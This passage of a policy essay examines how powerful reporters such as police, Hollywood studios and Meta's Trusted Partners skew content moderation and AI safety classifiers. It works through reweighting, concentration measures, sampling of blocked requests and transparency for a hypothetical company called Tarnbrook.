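A classifier could learn a bias from such requests even if all of them were correct. Suppose Tarnbrook accepts 500 police reports of lyrics containing real threats, and all 500 are drill. If its harmless examples contain no drill, the classifier can get every training example right by classifying any lyrics with London slang as threats. To correct this, Tarnbrook needs harmless drill lyrics and threatening lyrics from other genres, and the police are unlikely to send either.

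The Oversight Board asked Meta to make government bodies fill in a standard form with detailed evidence. Meta agreed in *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding A Veiled Threat of Violence* to standardise the process where it could, but said it doesn't usually require evidence from people who report content. It promised to re-review a random sample of government requests, but argued that a full study of bias across countries wasn't feasible at the time.

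The Board also wanted figures on these requests by country and agency. In its update for the second half of 2025, Meta said this work was complete, citing its reports for the EU and Turkey and some published case studies. Neither report covers the UK, so the public might again learn of a series of drill requests only through a freedom of information request.

### Meta's Trusted Partners

Meta's Trusted Partners are organisations with a separate channel for reporting posts on Facebook and Instagram. In February 2023 there were 465 of them in 122 countries, all unpaid. Internews, a nonprofit that supports independent media, is itself a partner. Its review of the programme, *Safety at Stake* (2023), draws on the experiences of 24 partners, gathered through interviews, surveys and informal discussions.

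Almost all the partners Internews interviewed had waited more than a month for some of Meta's replies, and almost all had sent reports that never got one. Internews waited 232 days for an answer about posts inciting hatred of LGBT people. After the Russian invasion, partners in Ukraine usually heard back within 24 to 72 hours, but partners in Ethiopia regularly waited weeks or months for answers to similar reports during the Tigray War. Two partners had stopped reporting, so Meta's records would have contained fewer reports from them regardless of what was happening in their countries.

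A small group can be a powerful reporter if it knows the right employee. Outside Ukraine, the partners with the best results had a personal contact at Meta and wrote to that person on WhatsApp or Signal. One partner's reports began to succeed when Meta assigned a new employee to its country. Another read about layoffs at Meta and worried that losing one contact would mean losing all replies. Internews couldn't find out whether reports sent through personal contacts got a case number.

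Meta replied that the sample was small and didn't give an accurate picture of the programme. It blamed the pandemic for the worst delays and said it generally expected to act within one to five days. The objection to the sample is partly fair, because Internews could reach only about 5% of partners and found them through its own contacts. But Meta had declined Internews's request to tell all its partners about the review. It also refused to release its response rates, which would have shown whether the sample was representative.

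It later released some, after a case in which a partner reported a video of a mob attack on a Haitian police station and Meta took eight days to remove it. Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* compares the second quarters of 2022 and 2024:

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Items reported | 11,800 | 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within 5 days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |

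Keeping up with four times as many reports is an improvement. But 31% of cases in 2022 took more than five days, so a median of about one day is consistent with the delays Internews described. If cases contained about the same number of items in both years, the number of late items grew from roughly 3,700 to 9,300. Meta breaks its figures down only by large regions such as Africa and Europe, so outsiders can't check whether Ethiopia caught up with Ukraine.

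Tarnbrook should also give case numbers to reports that employees receive by text message. It should track how long the slowest tenth of reports in each language take, because the median can look good while one group waits for months.

### Film studios, actors and AI video

Studios and actors have pressed for changes to AI models themselves. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced a video generator that could also produce speech. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, soon complained that videos infringing its members' films had "proliferated". The head of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA said rights holders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material, according to an NPR story carried by MPR News (2025). If Hollywood can't do this, a private person has very little chance of finding every video that uses their likeness or work.

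OpenAI had promised to generate performers' voices and likenesses only if they opted in. Users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston anyway, and he went to his union, SAG-AFTRA. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* describes a joint statement that followed from OpenAI, Cranston, the union and leading talent agencies. OpenAI called the videos "unintentional generations", strengthened its safeguards and promised to handle complaints quickly, The Decoder reports. OpenAI also paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and let the estates of historical figures request blocks, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Tightens Sora 2 Likeness Controls, Joins SAG-AFTRA on Opt-In Protocol*.

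OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of an effort to cut side projects that used a lot of computing power, so the complaints had little to do with it.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and a fake video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt went viral. Five studios sent legal letters, and ByteDance promised better safeguards. The Motion Picture Association then sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company, demanding "far more than general statements", according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). In a March letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), US senators told ByteDance to shut Seedance down immediately.

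On 17 August the MPA and ByteDance signed an agreement on safeguards for ByteDance's video and image models (Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) carries the Reuters report). They did not disclose the safeguards. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* points out that the deal mostly addresses what the models produce and doesn't settle whether ByteDance could train them on studio films. The studios also don't appear to be getting paid.

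The studios and Cranston's allies negotiated with the company about its safeguards, and the studios have a written commitment to continue those talks. An ordinary person can usually only fill out a complaint form. In one exception, ByteDance suspended a feature that generated a voice from a photo of a face after one Chinese blogger complained, according to the website Cliprise, although a blogger has an audience that most people lack.

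The studios would say that they received no privilege. Warner Bros. accused AI companies of infringing copyright to attract attention and adding safeguards only once legal pressure builds, according to The Decoder. On that view, the safeguards should have been there from the start, and the studios simply had the legal resources to demand them.

This is a good argument when a model copies a character that a studio owns. Copyright gives Disney a claim over a recognisable Marvel hero that an ordinary viewer doesn't have, so a company is right to treat Disney's complaint differently. But if ByteDance's filter also blocks lawful parodies or film reviews, the studios have gained control that copyright doesn't give them. Outsiders can't check whether it does while the terms are secret.

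The law is a weaker reason for treating Cranston differently from other people. Legal protection for a person's likeness varies by place, and SAG-AFTRA's president wants a new US law because the existing ones leave gaps. A teacher whose pupils make a humiliating fake video of them has much the same interest in stopping it as Cranston had, but less chance of reaching anyone at OpenAI. Blocking videos of historical figures is even harder to justify. A pause on all videos of King also blocks those made for history lessons, and many historical figures have no estate to request a block for them.

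The difference is partly technical. A company can teach a filter to recognise Cranston from public photographs, but it would need to obtain photographs of the teacher to do the same, which creates another privacy problem. A general rule avoids that problem. Cliprise reports that ByteDance also stopped users from creating real people's likenesses from uploaded photos, which would have protected the teacher as well as Tom Cruise. When a powerful reporter complains, Tarnbrook should ask whether a general rule would solve the problem before adding one name to a list.

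### Measuring concentration

Tarnbrook can measure how far a few reporters dominate by squaring each one's share of the accepted reports, adding the squares and dividing one by the total. If three reporters supply 50%, 30% and 20%, the result is

1 / (0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20²) = 1 / 0.38 ≈ 2.6

so the reports are about as concentrated as if 2.6 equal reporters had sent them.

If Tarnbrook accepted all 1,066 of its monthly priority reports and counted the bounty hunters as one source, its four sources would be only as diverse as 1.4 equal reporters. If the rights-holder group split its 900 reports evenly among six agencies and staff didn't notice the connection, the same reports would seem as diverse as 7.5 equal reporters.

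A low figure isn't always a sign of a problem. For child abuse material it might be exactly 1, because Tarnbrook has one hotline and the hotline is good. A higher figure doesn't rule out bias either, since three reporters with equal shares would score 3 even if they all worked only in English and reported only song lyrics. The figure is best used as a warning sign, calculated separately for each type of harm and for training examples as well as reports.

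### Reweighting, and when it backfires

Suppose 80% of reports about one kind of harm are in English, but a random sample of traffic suggests that English accounts for only 50% of that harm. Tarnbrook can restore the balance by weighting each report in training:

English: 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625

Other languages: 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5

Out of 1,000 reports, the 800 in English now count as 500, and so do the other 200.

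But the 200 reports contain no more information than before. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives

1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640

so the 1,000 weighted reports are about as informative as 640 equally weighted ones. Errors grow too. If 10 of the 200 reports have the wrong label, they rise from 1% of the total weight to 2.5%.

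The problem gets much worse for languages with few reports. If Swahili accounts for 5% of the harm but only one report in 1,000, that report gets a weight of 50. If the reporter misunderstood something, that mistake makes up 5% of what the classifier learns about the subject. A manipulator who knew the weights would write in Swahili, because each report counts 80 times as much as one in English and Tarnbrook probably has the fewest people able to check it.

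The target can also be wrong. If the random sample contained only 40 harmful requests, 20 of them in English, the true English share could be from about 35% to 65%. The right weight for other languages would then be between 1.75 and 3.25.

Tarnbrook should therefore limit weights to perhaps 3, an arbitrary but cautious number, and collect more examples wherever the formula gives a higher one. It should also reweight only within each type of harm, because requests about chemical weapons are very rare and weighting them by frequency would almost remove them from training. Reweighting can't help when there are no reports, as with the harmless drill lyrics.

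### Finding what nobody reported

Random sampling works very well for finding wrongly blocked requests, because staff only need to sample from the requests the classifier blocked. At the middle threshold, the classifier blocks 1,900 requests a day, and 53% of them are harmless. Reviewers who read a random 200 of these would find about 105 mistakes in a day or two, even if no one had complained.

Missed harms are much harder to find, because only about one in 10,000 of the requests that the classifier allows is harmful. Tarnbrook can find more of them by reading more of the requests that scored just under the threshold. Suppose 20,000 requests a day fall in that range. If staff read 1,000 of them and find four harmful ones, they can estimate that the range contains 80. But if they read 1,000 of the remaining 978,100 allowed requests and find nothing, there could still be about 2,900 harmful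 requests among them, by the same 3 / *n* rule as in the release tests. Tarnbrook still needs the hotline for harmful requests that the classifier scores as completely innocent, such as those using a code word that wasn't in its training data.

Sampling also means staff read the conversations of people nobody suspects of anything, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. Tarnbrook should tell users that it does this, remove names before reviewers see the text, and delete the samples after a fixed period.

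Another remedy is to reserve review time for ordinary users, so that the rights-holder group can't fill the whole queue by doubling its reports. At half an hour each, the 1,066 priority reports take 533 hours a month. Suppose Tarnbrook adds a fifth of that, or 107 hours, for the 30,000 clicks on the "report" button. If a first look takes two minutes, and the one click in 50 that describes a real failure takes another half hour, staff could review about 2,470 clicks and find 49 failures. The hotline's reports yield 36 in 20 hours, so this is an inefficient way to find failures in general, but it is worth doing because these failures come from people who have no other channel. Staff should choose the clicks at random within each language, or they will tend to pick the best-written complaints.

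Paying under-resourced groups helps where nobody at Tarnbrook can judge the reports. Twenty hours a month from a Swahili-speaking organisation, at an invented rate of $50 an hour, would cost $12,000 a year. At four minutes per request, the organisation could judge 300 requests a month, including some that the classifier blocked. Tarnbrook should pay for hours worked rather than reports accepted, since paying per report rewards volume. Trusted flaggers already do this kind of work without funding, and Internews found that partners in some countries also took on personal risk.

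Appeals can correct a decision for the person who files one, but they are a poor way to measure how often the classifier is wrong, because few users file them. After the drill decision, Meta let more users appeal its specialist teams' decisions to the Oversight Board. Meta's *Expanding User Appeals to the Oversight Board* reports over 200,000 eligible decisions in August 2024 and about 220 appeals, or roughly one in 900. Some users may have accepted the decision, and others may not have noticed the option or thought it worth the trouble. At that rate, Tarnbrook's 1,000 wrongly blocked users a day would file about one appeal a day.

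Meta has long resisted allowing some appeals, arguing that ordinary reviewers lack the context its specialists have. In the drill case, a mistake in Meta's system let the person who posted the clip appeal to an ordinary reviewer, who restored it. The police wrote again eight days later, and the specialists removed it a second time. The ordinary reviewer, who didn't have the police's information, had reached the same result as the Oversight Board. This is a reason to let someone who hasn't heard from the reporter decide the appeal, though one case doesn't prove that less context is better. Tarnbrook shouldn't automatically train on successful appeals, because people who wanted a harmful answer can appeal too.

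If Tarnbrook could adopt only one of these remedies, it should sample blocked requests. Sampling needs no cooperation from outsiders, takes a few days of work a month, and finds wrongly blocked requests, which priority reporters almost never mention.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Tarnbrook's admission terms already require yearly counts for each reporter. Figures by type of reporter would let outsiders see what kind of error each group brings to staff's attention. With the numbers used so far, and the remaining ones invented, a month might look like this:

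| Source | Cases reviewed | Classifier was wrong | Of these, harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-holder group | 900 | 891 | 0 |
| Bounty hunters | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Child-protection hotline | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| Government tester | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Ordinary users | 2,470 | 49 | 30 |
| Random sample of blocked requests | 200 | 105 | 105 |

Without the last row, only 30 of 1,042 confirmed errors (3%) would be false positives. Tarnbrook should add how many training examples came from each source and how long each waited. It should also break the figures down by language, since all 36 of the hotline's cases might be in English.

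Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Meta keeps its list of Trusted Partners secret for their safety, and Internews agreed with this. Internews also didn't name most of the countries in its review, because Meta has at most a handful of partners in each. A militia could work out who complained from a line like "Ethiopia, threats by militias, 3 reports". Detailed figures on missed jailbreaks could help attackers, and some governments forbid companies to disclose government requests. Partners also worried about Meta employees who deal with the governments they were reporting, so a company also has to restrict which employees can see a reporter's name.

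None of this justifies withholding totals. Internews asked Meta for average response times. Meta mentioned data protection law, and Internews reasonably answered that an average identifies nobody. Tarnbrook could merge small countries into larger groups, replace counts under ten with "fewer than 10", and delay sensitive figures by six months. An outside auditor could see the full data under a confidentiality agreement. Government bodies need less protection than small charities, so Tarnbrook should name them and give their exact numbers unless the law forbids it.

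### When unequal influence is fair

Giving every reporter equal influence would be a bad goal. The hotline knows code words that 30,000 ordinary users don't, and the police may know that two gangs are about to start shooting. A system that counted every click equally would favour whoever could organise the most clicks, and speakers of small languages would again be at a disadvantage. Companies also have legal duties to copyright owners that they don't have to people who merely dislike a video.

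Critics see priority reporting as an indirect form of private or state censorship. The police got the drill track removed without claiming that it broke the law, going to court, or telling the people affected that the police were involved, and a rapper lost an account. A studio that negotiates a filter in private can likewise get more than a judge would have granted. The dispute over Frontex is about the same worry, that a request from a powerful body has the effect of an order.

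It goes too far to call every such request censorship, since companies may set rules stricter than the law, and Meta turned down a few of the police's 28 requests. But the critics' worry is more serious when requests change a classifier. Someone whose post is removed can at least point to the post, but when a reporter's examples change a classifier, people lose answers to questions the reporter never saw, and no one can tell them whose report was responsible.

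Expertise is a good reason to read a report first and to believe the reporter about facts that others can check, but not to let the reporter decide what the policy should forbid or to accept their word as the only evidence. A legal right justifies blocking only what the right covers, so Tarnbrook should test the filter on parodies and quotations to make sure it blocks nothing more.

Tarnbrook can test its decisions by asking whether it would have done the same if an unknown person had sent the same evidence. Meta would probably have left the drill track up if an unknown person had reported it, since there was little evidence of a threat without the police's authority. Disney's complaint about a copied character should pass the test, allowing that only the owner can assert the copyright. Cranston's complaint should pass too, so the teacher is entitled to the same protection.
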